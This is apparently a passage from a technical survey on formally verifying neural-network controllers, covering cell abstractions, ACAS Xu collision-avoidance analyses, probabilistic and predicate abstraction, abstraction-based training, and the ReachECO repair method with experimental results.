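Having a controller act more often usually improves its performance but makes a cell-based proof harder. For example, the boxes in the taxiing study are each 0.17 metres wide if they cover the 22 metres across the runway from which the training images came. An aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. With one action per second, it crosses about five boxes per step. With 100 actions per second, it moves less than a centimetre per step, but the graph still needs an edge to the next box because an aircraft near the border can cross it.

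After that step, the graph records only which box the aircraft is in, so the abstract aircraft may be at the far side of that box and ready to cross again. It can therefore move sideways at up to 17 metres per second. In the experiments in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, the verifier proved 90 per cent of the state space safe at one action per second, 76 per cent at 10 and none at 100.

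The remedy proposed there is to model the controller as acting continuously. For each box, the method fits a linear function of the state to the network's output and adds an interval for the error. An existing tool for differential equations can then enclose the plant's motion, with the linear function in place of the network. The time step between boxes no longer has to match the interval between actions, so it can be long enough for the aircraft to travel some distance. The linear function also preserves the link between position and action, up to the error interval. The function must hold wherever the state may move during the step, so the method fits it over a region larger than the box and enlarges this region if the computed motion leaves it.

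This raised the provably safe share to 84 per cent, but that figure depends on error intervals that remain unproved for most of the boxes. The method estimates the intervals, and a network verifier must then confirm them. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could not settle about 80 per cent of these queries, even though α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 12 hours. They confirmed most of the rest and refuted a few, in which the network exceeded the interval by around 5 per cent. Widening every interval by 10 per cent reduced the safe share only to 83 per cent, so the result does not depend much on the exact widths.

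### Collision avoidance in closed loop

The open-loop queries on the ACAS Xu networks described earlier cannot show that the advised turns prevent collisions, because whether the aircraft collide also depends on how they both move and on all later advice.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied the closed loop with two open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises them to turn. Both use neural networks to compress a large table of scores. For VerticalCAS, this reduces storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, but the networks give the same advice as the table only 94.9 per cent of the time, so a guarantee for the table would not carry over to the networks.

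In HorizontalCAS, the aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. A near mid-air collision means they have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. To allow for imperfect pilots, the plant model treats a "weak left" as a turn of anywhere between 1 and 2 degrees per second. The other aircraft may also turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe within suitable limits on the aircraft's motion, although for VerticalCAS they assumed the other aircraft flies level. With looser limits, the abstraction contained possible collisions, and they had to change the controllers to restore the guarantee, for example by lowering the penalty for issuing alerts.

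*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that the HorizontalCAS analysis used 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time, most of it spent on the networks. To analyse the larger ACAS Xu networks over a wide range of speeds, Bak and Tran changed the controller so that it rounds the state to the centre of a cell before running the network. If the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation are fixed, the controller's advice is constant on each cell, so it can be found by running the network once, without a network verifier.

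Their search starts from the collisions and works backwards. For a given turn rate, one second of flight is an invertible linear map, so they can compute exactly which states lead to a given set of collisions. They then run the network on every cell that overlaps those states and keep only the parts where it gives the advice in question. They repeat this until nothing is left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which counts as a permitted start. Because they keep the exact part of each cell instead of enlarging it to the whole cell, errors do not build up from step to step.

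At the coarsest setting, Bak and Tran had to check 1,267,200 sets of collision states. They usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the starting state without rounding, the original networks also led to a collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

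Random simulation can also find collisions but misses the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft begin at different altitudes. In the resulting collisions, the network-controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search found no collision. It required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS, the search took 61 seconds, or at most about two hours of processor time. The comparison somewhat favors the backward method, because they assume that the other aircraft flies straight and that the controlled one follows advice exactly and immediately.

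The safety proof applies only to the controller with rounding. Repeated refinement must end either with such a proof, which leaves the safety of the original networks undecided, or with a real collision. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof does not exclude a collision between checks. They note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to continuous time.

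### Random disturbances and intervals of probability

Julian and Kochenderfer give the mountain car a random disturbance, but their proof allows it to take any value within its bounds at every step. This worst-case treatment fails if the noise is unbounded. Under Gaussian noise, for example, every cell may have an edge to every other, and backward marking then marks the whole graph.

The verifier can instead bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Each edge then needs a transition probability, which usually depends on where in the cell the system is. Suppose a gust shifts the cart after every move by a distance drawn uniformly from [−0.25, 0.25] metres. From a position x in [1, 2], the next position is below 1 metre with probability 2 − x. For the cell [1.2, 1.3], this probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the verifier labels the edge with the interval [0.7, 0.8]. For the cell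 [1, 2], the interval is [0, 1], which gives no information.

A graph with such intervals is an interval Markov chain. If the controller can take several actions within a cell, each action has its own set of intervals, and the model is an interval Markov decision process. Let V_k(s) be an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell from s within k steps. V_k is 1 for every unsafe cell, and V₀ is 0 for every other. For a cell s that is not unsafe, the verifier computes

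V_{k+1}(s) = max Σ p(s′)·V_k(s′),

where the sum runs over the successors s′. The maximum is over the possible actions and over all probabilities p(s′) that lie in their intervals and add up to 1.

For example, suppose a cell has two successors, with failure probabilities of at most 0.02 and 0.1. The probability of moving to the first lies in [0.7, 0.8], and the probability of moving to the second lies in [0.2, 0.3]. The worst case gives the second successor as much probability as possible, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.044. If every edge carries the interval [0, 1], all the probability goes to the worst successor, and the calculation reduces to backward marking. Over unlimited time, unbounded noise often makes failure certain, so a useful bound normally covers a fixed number of steps.

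### Letting a trained network choose the cells

A cell described only by a set of possible motions has to be small if the motion varies within it, but it can be much larger if it has its own linear equation of motion. For example, if a plant's speed is x², the best constant approximation on the cell [0.75, 1] is wrong by up to 0.22, while the best straight line is wrong by less than 0.01.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use a ReLU network to find such cells and their equations together. Here the network replaces the plant and not the controller. For a plant ẋ = f(x) without outside disturbances, they train a network M and prove that ‖f(x) − M(x)‖ ≤ ε everywhere in the region of interest. The abstract plant is

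ẋ = M(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d may change freely over time. As with a substitute controller and its error bound ρ, this is sound because some permitted d always makes up the difference between ẋ and M(x).

To obtain the error bound, Abate and colleagues first train the network on sample points. The solver dReal then searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, they add that state and others nearby to the samples and train again. If it shows that no such state exists, the bound is proved.

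Each region in which M is linear corresponds to one combination of active and inactive neurons and becomes a mode of a hybrid automaton. SpaceEx, an existing tool for automata with linear dynamics, computes which states the automaton can reach. Few of the possible combinations occur in practice. The network for a jet-engine model had 26 hidden neurons, which allow about 67 million combinations, but only eight modes.

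On the jet engine, the whole procedure took 215 seconds, while Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, took 1.3 seconds. On a steam governor, the times were 219 and 62 seconds. The neural abstraction did better on models that Flow* handles badly. On one, Flow*'s error grew out of control before the end of the run, while the neural abstraction gave a proof in 308 seconds. Flow* produced no result for three others, including two whose equations become infinitely steep at some points, but the neural abstraction verified each in under a minute.

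All these models have few variables, and Abate and colleagues identify the error proof and the number of modes as the main obstacles to larger ones. SpaceEx also follows the motion only up to a fixed time, between 1 and 2 time units in these experiments, so the method cannot provide the proofs over unbounded time that a plain graph of cells can. None of the models includes a neural-network controller. Adding a ReLU controller would divide the modes further, because its neurons also switch between active and inactive across the state space.

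## Grouping states by logical predicates chosen for the policy

A grid of boxes works for plants with a handful of state variables. Planning tasks such as restacking blocks or delivering packages usually have more, but the variables take whole-number values and the controller, which planning researchers call a policy, picks from a short list of actions. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) group the states of these tasks by predicates, which are conditions such as x ≥ 3 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same abstract state if each predicate has the same truth value in both.

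With k predicates there are at most 2^k abstract states, and the verifier builds only those that it can reach from the initial ones. Predicate abstraction was already a standard technique for systems without neural networks, where it keeps every action that the system permits. Policy predicate abstraction keeps only the actions that the network selects. There is a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B under an action if at least one real state s in A meets three conditions:

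- the policy selects the action in s,
- the action is possible in s,
- the action can lead from s to a state in B.

An action may have several possible outcomes (a block may slip, for example), and the abstraction is sound because the verifier considers each of them.

### Two predicates and two actions

Suppose the cart now stands a whole number x of metres from the wall and starts at 5 or 6. The action "advance" moves it 3 metres towards the wall, and "stay" leaves it where it is. A distance of 0 or less is a collision. The network gives "stay" a score of 1 and "advance" a score of

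ReLU(x − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − x),

which is the distance between x and 2.5. The policy takes the action with the higher score, so the cart advances from 4, 5 and 6 metres and stays at 2 and 3. It would also advance from 1 metre and hit the wall, but it never gets there. From 5 it moves to 2 and stops, and from 6 it moves to 3 and stops.

The predicates x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 4 give three abstract states: "far" (4, 5 and 6), "near" (1, 2 and 3) and "collision". The policy always advances from far, and every such move ends in near. To find out whether it can advance from near into a collision, the verifier looks for a whole number x that satisfies

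1 ≤ x ≤ 3, x − 3 ≤ 0 and ReLU(x − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − x) > 1.

This query goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Here x = 1 is a solution, so the abstraction has a transition from near to collision and the verifier cannot yet prove safety. Like the queries of Sun and colleagues, this one covers the state, the network and the plant together.

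Ordinary predicate abstraction could not prove this cart safe with any set of predicates, because it leaves out the network. The plant alone allows a cart at 2 metres to advance into the wall.

### Avoiding exact queries

Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, can answer such queries exactly, but every ReLU neuron adds a case distinction. Vinzent and colleagues found this too slow to be practical and tried several ways to avoid or simplify the exact query.

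The check that takes the least computation ignores the network and tests only whether the action could lead from A to B. Advancing from far never causes a collision, because 4 − 3 is still 1, so this check rules out that transition.

The next test includes the network but lets the state variables take any real value, so Marabou can answer the query. If Marabou finds no real solution, there is no integer solution either. If it finds one, the verifier can use the bounds Marabou computed to simplify the exact query. In far, for example, x − 2.5 is always positive and 2.5 − x is always negative, so both ReLU neurons have a fixed status and Z3 has no cases left to distinguish.

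Branch and bound avoids using Z3 for these queries. For near, Marabou might return x = 1.2, which is not a possible state. The verifier then runs two more queries, one with x ≤ 1 and one with x ≥ 2. The first gives x = 1 and the second has no solution. Accepting every real-valued solution is also sound but may add false transitions. In the experiments, the exact branch-and-bound method took only slightly longer than this.

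Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand in 2022, and their verifier was fastest with a medium number of them. With too few predicates, each query covers a large region of network inputs and takes long to answer, while with too many, the number of abstract states grows very quickly. For larger sets of predicates, verification with the network was even faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, which leaves the network out, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states.

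Predicate abstraction was compared with two simpler methods, listing every reachable state and bounded model checking. Listing the states took less than a second on a small racetrack, where predicate abstraction proved nothing until its predicates distinguished every state. On all other tasks, listing the states exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory. Bounded model checking, which chains together one copy of the network for each step, found some violations that take only a few steps, but it never checked more than seven steps on those tasks within 12 hours.

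### When the policy picks another action

In the example, the abstract path from far to near to collision is spurious. The plant's dynamics allow a cart that starts at 5 metres to follow it, moving to 2 and then to −1, but the policy selects "stay" at 2 metres. The abstraction contains the last transition only because the policy advances from 1 metre, which belongs to the same abstract state as 2 metres. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, call this policy-induced spuriousness and adapt CEGAR to handle it.

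The procedure first checks, without considering the network, whether the sequence of actions can lead from an initial state to an unsafe one. If it cannot, the verifier refines the abstraction using the condition that fails, as in ordinary predicate abstraction. If it can, the solver returns one concrete run, and the verifier evaluates the network at each state in it. If the policy selects the required action every time, the violation is real. Otherwise, let s be the first state where the policy selects a different action, and let w be the witness, the state in the same group for which the solver found the transition. In the example, s is 2 and w is 1.

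The 2023 work offers two ways to choose new predicates. Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1, where s(v) is the value of v in s. Witness splitting separates s only from w. For each variable whose value differs between the two, it adds one predicate that places the boundary next to w. For the cart, concretization exclusion adds x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3, and witness splitting adds x > 1.

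After splitting the group that contains s, the verifier must also separate the earlier states that lead to different parts. It does this by tracing each new predicate back through the run, computing its weakest precondition, which is the condition that must hold before an action for the predicate to hold afterwards. Since "advance" subtracts 3, x > 1 holds after it exactly when x > 4 held before. Witness splitting adds x > 1 and x > 4, and the new groups are {5, 6}, {4}, {2, 3}, {1} and collision. The cart starts in {5, 6}, moves to {2, 3} and stays there, which proves it safe. Without x > 4, the states 4, 5 and 6 would still form one group, with a transition to 1. Concretization exclusion also gives a proof here, but it puts each of the six positions in its own group.

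The procedure checks only one concrete run per round, so it may miss a real violation that uses the same actions from another start state. An exact check would need a query with a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues avoid this query and still prove that the procedure eventually decides every case. Each refinement separates at least two real states that were in the same group, so Clarke and colleagues' termination argument for finite systems also applies here.

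### Experiments with automatic refinement

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In Blocksworld, the policy restacks four, six or eight blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the sliding-tile puzzle, it must keep certain tiles out of certain positions, and in Transport it must not drive an overloaded truck across a bridge. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The results below are for runs with witness splitting.

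| Task | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Time for decided policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 seconds to 7.0 hours |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 minutes to 8.1 hours |
| Sliding tiles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 minutes to 11.7 hours |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 to 64 seconds |

Witness splitting decided 20 policies and concretization exclusion decided 17, although concretization exclusion was faster on 11, mostly easier ones. The search order mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The verifier first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this rule, witness splitting decided only 13 policies.

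The experiments compared the method with nuXmv, a general model checker, by translating the network into nuXmv's input language. None of nuXmv's six algorithms proved any policy safe. On the six unsafe policies, nuXmv was about 10 to 22 times faster than the method on three and at least 11 times slower on the other three, all for Transport. All six violations took four steps or fewer, so the experiments provide little evidence about finding longer ones. The comparison also does not show how the method would perform against a closed-loop verifier designed for neural networks, because nuXmv has no special support for them.

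Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which s and w differ, even if the variable has no influence on the policy's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to select only the variables that influence it. Their method starts at w, moves some variables partway towards s, and uses Marabou to check whether the policy's choice could change. Variables that can move together without changing the choice are irrelevant. Excluding them reduced the number of predicates added for policy-induced spuriousness, but the verifier then needed more rounds and ended with about as many predicates in total. On nine of the 16 policies that at least one variant solved, choosing variables and split points at random gave average times of the same order of magnitude as the best variant.

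Repeating each run with ten random seeds also showed that the results depend heavily on which counterexamples and witnesses the solvers return. For every variant, the standard deviation was of the same order as the mean on at least half of the 16 policies. One eight-block policy that was undecided in the earlier experiments was proved safe in at least one of the ten runs with the original method. Small differences in time or in the number of decided policies are therefore weak evidence that one refinement method is better than another.

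### Bounding the probability of failure

These proofs treat every possible outcome of an action as one that may occur each time, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) analyzes policies that themselves choose at random, over a limited number of steps.

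In the 2026 model, each action has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities, so an abstract transition leads to a probability distribution over abstract states. The probabilities are exact, whereas the interval models described earlier give a range for each one. However, it is uncertain which real state in the group the system occupies, and hence which distribution applies.

Suppose "advance" moves the cart 4 metres instead of 3 with probability 0.1. From 5 metres, the cart reaches {2, 3} with probability 0.9 and {1} with probability 0.1. From 6 metres, it always reaches {2, 3}, so the group {5, 6} has two possible distributions, and the verifier uses the worse one. The cart stays safe in {2, 3} and always crashes from {1}, so the probability of a collision is at most 0.1. This bound is exact, because a cart that starts at 5 metres crashes with that probability.

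The verifier computes the largest failure probability over all initial abstract states and all such choices. This is an upper bound on the real failure probability from any permitted start. To get a lower bound, it adds the probabilities of unsafe paths that real runs can follow from a common starting state under the policy. Refinement narrows the gap between the bounds to at most 0.05 in the main experiments.

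Refinement is harder than before because a counterexample can now contain many paths. It consists of an initial abstract state and a choice of transitions whose unsafe paths together exceed the permitted probability. Any of these paths may be spurious because of the plant or the policy. Even if every path is real, the counterexample can be spurious because the paths may not share a concrete starting state. Suppose two unsafe paths each have probability 0.1, but one starts only at 5 metres and the other only at 6. The abstraction may add their probabilities to give a total of 0.2, although neither start has a failure probability above 0.1. The plant alone may rule out a common start, or it may allow one that the policy rules out. In both cases, the verifier adds predicates that separate the starting states, such as x ≤ 5.

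The verifier tests only one selected set of paths when it checks whether the policy allows a common start, so it may refine the abstraction even though another set would have proved the policy unsafe. The extra refinement takes time, but Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm still terminates with the correct answer, again because there are finitely many states.

They tested 32 policies on versions of the same tasks in which blocks, tiles or packages could slip at random. The method narrowed the interval to the required width for 16 policies within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. For ten of these, the interval was [0.95, 1] or [0.99, 1], so the policy is very likely to fail in the worst case. Only nine of the 32 policies, all for restacking four or six blocks, received an upper bound below 1. Three of these bounds came from unfinished runs, and the lowest of the nine was 0.19. The method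 can therefore measure how unsafe a policy is, but these experiments do not show that it can certify a small risk.

Much of the difficulty came from the number of paths. On eight policies, the verifier collected more than 10,000 unsafe paths for a single counterexample, and six of those runs did not finish. The five probabilistic model checkers used for comparison did much worse. Only Storm finished, and only on one six-block policy, where it took 180 seconds and the new method took 79. Like nuXmv, these tools have no special support for neural networks, and several could handle only a rounded version of the network.

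### What the method requires of the model and the network

Policy predicate abstraction, as implemented, needs state variables with finitely many whole-number values, actions from a finite list, and updates that are linear in the state. Few physical plants meet these conditions unless they are first simplified, and the simplification would need its own soundness proof. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues wrote that the approach could in principle handle continuous states, but the 2026 paper still leaves this to future work. Marabou already works with real numbers, so individual queries might become easier with continuous states, but the termination proofs would no longer apply.

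A safety proof also does not show whether the policy completes its task. In the basic version, a run stops when the policy selects an impossible action, and it counts as safe if it has not reached an unsafe state. A common remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that are possible in the current state. This complicates the queries because the verifier must also consider which of the competing actions are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, report that their improvements make verification with this restriction almost as fast as without it. In the probabilistic experiments, however, verification ran out of time or memory for nine of the 13 policies with the restriction.

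Network size also limits the method. On one set of four-block policies, verification took 370 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 25,081 seconds with 64. The number of refinement rounds hardly changed (11 and 10), so almost all of the increase came from slower rounds, probably because the queries contain the larger network. Policies made of many decision trees may avoid much of this slowdown. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, applied the method to such policies and found them much faster to verify than neural ones, with competitive performance on the tasks.

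## Training controllers that already act on abstract states

The verification methods described so far start from a trained network and must determine which actions it can take across a whole region of states. Jin, Tian and colleagues argue in *Trainify* (2022) that engineers should instead divide the state space into cells before training. The controller then receives only the cell that contains the current state, so it takes the same action everywhere in that cell. The verifier finds this action by running the network once, without computing bounds on the network, and then only has to compute where the plant can go from the cell under that action.

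Suppose the cart's controller sees only whether the cart is in [0, 1) or [1, 2], and the cart cannot move backwards. In the cell nearer the wall, the only safe constant action is 0, because the cart might already be at the wall. In the farther cell, any move of up to 1 metre is safe. Two cells are therefore enough to prove that the cart never hits the wall. With the original controller, interval arithmetic could not prove this no matter how small the cells were.

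The drawback is that a cart starting at 0.99 metres never moves, while the original controller would bring it ever closer to the wall. Finer cells reduce this loss. With cells of width h, the controller can move the cart by the distance between the wall and the near edge of its cell, so the cart stops within h of the wall. Stopping within a centimetre takes 200 cells, and as with any uniform grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

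### Splitting cells between rounds of training

Trainify starts with coarse cells and repeats four steps.

1. Train the network with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network has two inputs for each state variable, the lower and upper ends of the cell.
2. Run the network once for each cell that the loop can reach, and build the graph of cells as before, with a box around the plant's possible next states.
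3. Use a model checker to test the required properties on this graph. They can include reaching a goal as well as staying safe.
4. If a property fails, halve the cells where it fails, along the variables that the property mentions, and train again.

If the cart must come within half a metre of the wall, the two-cell controller fails the check because the cart can stay in [0, 1) forever. Trainify would split this cell in half, and the controller could then learn to move the cart half a metre when it is in [0.5, 1).

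Unlike the CEGAR methods described earlier, Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is spurious. Splitting a cell can be useful even when the counterexample is spurious, because the controller may then choose a different action in each half. But each round retrains the controller, which can break a property that held before, so Trainify rechecks every property each time. Jin and colleagues give no proof that the loop ends.

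In the second step, Trainify finds the sides of each box with SciPy, a library of numerical routines. Such routines generally search for a maximum without proving that they have found it, so a box may be too small and the graph may lack a real transition. A proof needs guaranteed bounds. The worked example by Jin and colleagues contains a box that is too small. For a mountain car with position in [0, 0.2], speed in [0, 0.02] and an engine action of 0.001, they give 0.0165 as the highest next speed, but their equations give 0.0189 for a car at position 0.2 with speed 0.02. This may be only a slip in the text.

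They tested Trainify on six standard control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. The final controllers satisfied the property in all 16 cases, as expected, because the training loop continues until they do. They also trained ordinary networks for the same tasks and analysed them with Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool. It proved the property in eight cases, left two undecided and did not support the other six. In simulation, the ordinary controllers violated the property in three of the eight cases that Verisig 2.0 had not proved.

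Network size hardly affects Trainify's verification time. Trainify took 27 seconds to prove that the mountain car reaches the top when the network had 16 neurons per layer, and 29 seconds when it had 200. Verisig 2.0 took 46 and 3,709 seconds, respectively. On one small task, however, Trainify took 89 seconds and Verisig 2.0 only 4.6. Trainify's figures are averages per round, and Jin and colleagues do not report the number of rounds, so its total verification time is unknown.

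### Fixing the cells before training

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, choose the cells once and leave them unchanged. They insert an "abstraction layer" between the network's inputs and its first hidden layer. For a variable x with lowest value L and cells of width d, this layer outputs

L + d·⌊(x − L)/d⌋ and L + d·⌊(x − L)/d⌋ + d,

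where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. If L is 0 and d is 0.1, for example, an input of 0.35 becomes the pair 0.3 and 0.4. Training adjusts the rest of the network and leaves this layer alone, so existing training algorithms need no other change.

They wanted to avoid bounding the network because the bounds can quickly become very loose. In one example, they analysed an ordinary controller with Polar, a tool that approximates the network and the plant by polynomials and adds an interval for the error. Between the third and fourth steps, the network's error interval grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the plant's grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

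Their own tool, BBReach, follows boxes of states through the closed loop. It splits each box along the cell borders, runs the network at one point in each piece, and encloses the plant's motion under the resulting action, including the motion between samples. Suppose the two-cell cart moves 1 metre from the farther cell and stays still in the nearer one. BBReach splits the box [0.5, 1.5] at 1, then keeps [0.5, 1) where it is and moves [1, 1.5] to [0, 0.5].

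Repeated splitting can make the number of boxes grow exponentially, so BBReach also merges neighbouring boxes that nearly line up. The two pieces in the cart example would become a single interval from 0 to 1. With two state variables and a tolerance of 0.02, it would merge

[0.08, 0.16] × [0.30, 0.40] and [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42]

into [0.08, 0.25] × [0.30, 0.42]. The merged box covers both originals and a little more, so the analysis remains sound. In the experiments, merging kept the number of boxes small and stable, while without it the number grew rapidly.

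Tian and colleagues tested seven tasks with two to six state variables and trained four networks for each. BBReach verified all 28 of its controllers. On ordinary networks with the same hidden layers, Polar verified 24 of 28, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it supports. As with Trainify, each tool analysed different trained controllers, so the results compare two ways of building a verified system and don't show how the tools would perform on the same one.

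On an adaptive cruise control task with six variables, BBReach took about 15 seconds on one processor core, whether the network had three layers of 20 neurons or four layers of 100. Polar took 84 seconds on the smaller network and 677 on the larger. Polar was often faster on small networks, and in one case it took 3 seconds to BBReach's 43. BBReach's largest reported speedup over Polar, a factor of 182, was measured with BBReach on 20 cores and Polar on one. With one core each, BBReach was about 21 times faster on the same task. Cell size affects BBReach's running time much more than network size does, and very fine cells made it far slower.

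### Controllers made of lookup tables

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) replaces the network's arithmetic with Boolean logic. The controller first compares each measurement with a list of thresholds and produces one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the measurement is at or above that threshold. With thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, a cart position of 1.2 metres becomes the bits 110. The thresholds divide the state space into cells of states with the same bits, and the controller takes the same action throughout each cell.

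The bits then pass through layers of lookup tables, usually two. Each table takes six bits from the previous layer and returns one bit, so 64 stored bits define it. For each component of the action, the controller counts the 1s in a group of the last layer's output bits, and a final table converts the count into that component's value.

Gradient descent cannot train such tables directly because their outputs change only in jumps, so training uses a surrogate gradient, which estimates the effect of changing a table's inputs by comparing the values it stores. Training also selects which six bits each table reads. The finished controller compiles into a digital circuit that computes exactly the function the verifier analyses, without floating-point rounding. On a reprogrammable chip, the standard version with 1,024 tables per layer selects an action in 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds.

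### Repairing the cells that fail

When such a controller fails a check, retraining may fix the fault but can change the controller's behaviour everywhere. Kresse and colleagues therefore developed ReachECO, which changes the actions in selected cells and leaves the rest of the controller as it was. The name refers to engineering change orders, which are small corrections to a finished circuit.

Changing the last action before a violation is often too late to prevent it. In the adaptive cruise control (ACC) task, a car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can slow its approach to the car in front by up to 100 m/s², roughly ten times what an ordinary car can do. If it is closing at 40 m/s, it needs 40²/200 = 8 metres to avoid a collision. Suppose the controller coasts at 9 metres and brakes fully from the next step onwards. It starts braking at 5 metres, is still closing at 30 m/s with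 1.5 metres left, and collides during the following step. It could have avoided the collision by braking fully from 9 metres, two actions before its last.

ReachECO analyses the loop forwards, one step at a time. If the controller's action in some box can lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the previous box and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. In the example, no action helps at 1.5 or 5 metres, but braking at 9 metres does. An action can lead to several boxes, so each of these boxes, and each of their successors up to the required number of steps, must also have a safe action.

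During this search, ReachECO also collects boxes from which none of the permitted repair actions can prevent a violation. These boxes form part of the losing set, which contains all states from which a violation is unavoidable. Once the state at 5 metres is known to be losing, a later search can immediately reject coasting at 9 metres.

Two boxes in the same cell may need different repairs, but the controller can take only one action per cell. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe continuation it has found and uses a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs. Where possible, the solver picks actions close to the original ones. If no choice works, ReachECO searches further back in time. After a repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

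### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe to horizon H if the computed enclosure of all states visited during the first H steps, including those between samples, contains no unsafe state. If one step's enclosure also contains the next step's, the analysis stops and the horizon is infinite. In tasks with a goal, a run counts as safe from the moment it reaches the goal.

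ReachECO is sound because it returns a controller only after the forward analysis has passed. It also terminates, because each repair rules out the current controller and there are only finitely many controllers for a finite set of cells and actions. The proof assumes a finite horizon and a constraint solver that finds a solution whenever one exists.

ReachECO is guaranteed to return a certified controller if it tries every action and some controller on the same cells passes its analysis over the chosen number of steps. If it tries only some actions, this completeness guarantee applies only when those include the actions of such a controller. When ReachECO returns no controller, a safe one that needs finer cells or tighter enclosures may still exist. In the experiments, Kresse and colleagues always limited the list of actions because trying them all would have taken too long.

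### Results on three tasks

Five controllers trained for ACC collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

Repairs were much faster when ReachECO had more information about the losing set. With starting distances of up to 30 metres, a repair took 163 seconds on average without using the losing set, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned part of it during the search, and 3 seconds when it received the exact set. With distances of up to 100 metres, the search without the exact set was feasible only when full braking was the single repair action, and it then took 19 seconds.

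With the exact losing set, ReachECO took 2 seconds at 100 metres and changed the action in 8 per cent of states. Retraining the same controllers on the failures the verifier found also led to certificates, but it took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97 per cent of states. Continuing to train an ordinary network with a reward for keeping its distance left collisions in all five runs.

In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a dock without exceeding a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. The controller's thresholds define about 689 million cells. ReachECO certified all three controllers until they docked, which took more than 850 steps of analysis and between 15 and 65 minutes. It changed no cells in one controller, five in another and 3,309 in the third, which had violated the limit in 24 per cent of simulated runs from the initial region. This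 last repair changed less than a thousandth of a per cent of the cells, but its circuit needed about 6,400 lookup tables, which almost doubled the size of the controller.

In Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the controller in 42 seconds. Some of these cells are in regions that almost none of the simulated runs entered. The changes may have prevented a rare collision, or they may have been unnecessary because the original controller was already safe and the violation was a false alarm.

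### A different controller from the one already built

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about the new controller does not apply to a conventional network already in use, even if both learned the same task. The owner of an existing network has to replace it or round its inputs. Bak and Tran rounded the inputs for ACAS Xu, and their safety proof applied only to the rounded version. This objection matters little for a controller that nobody has built yet, where the main concern is how much the coarse inputs reduce performance.

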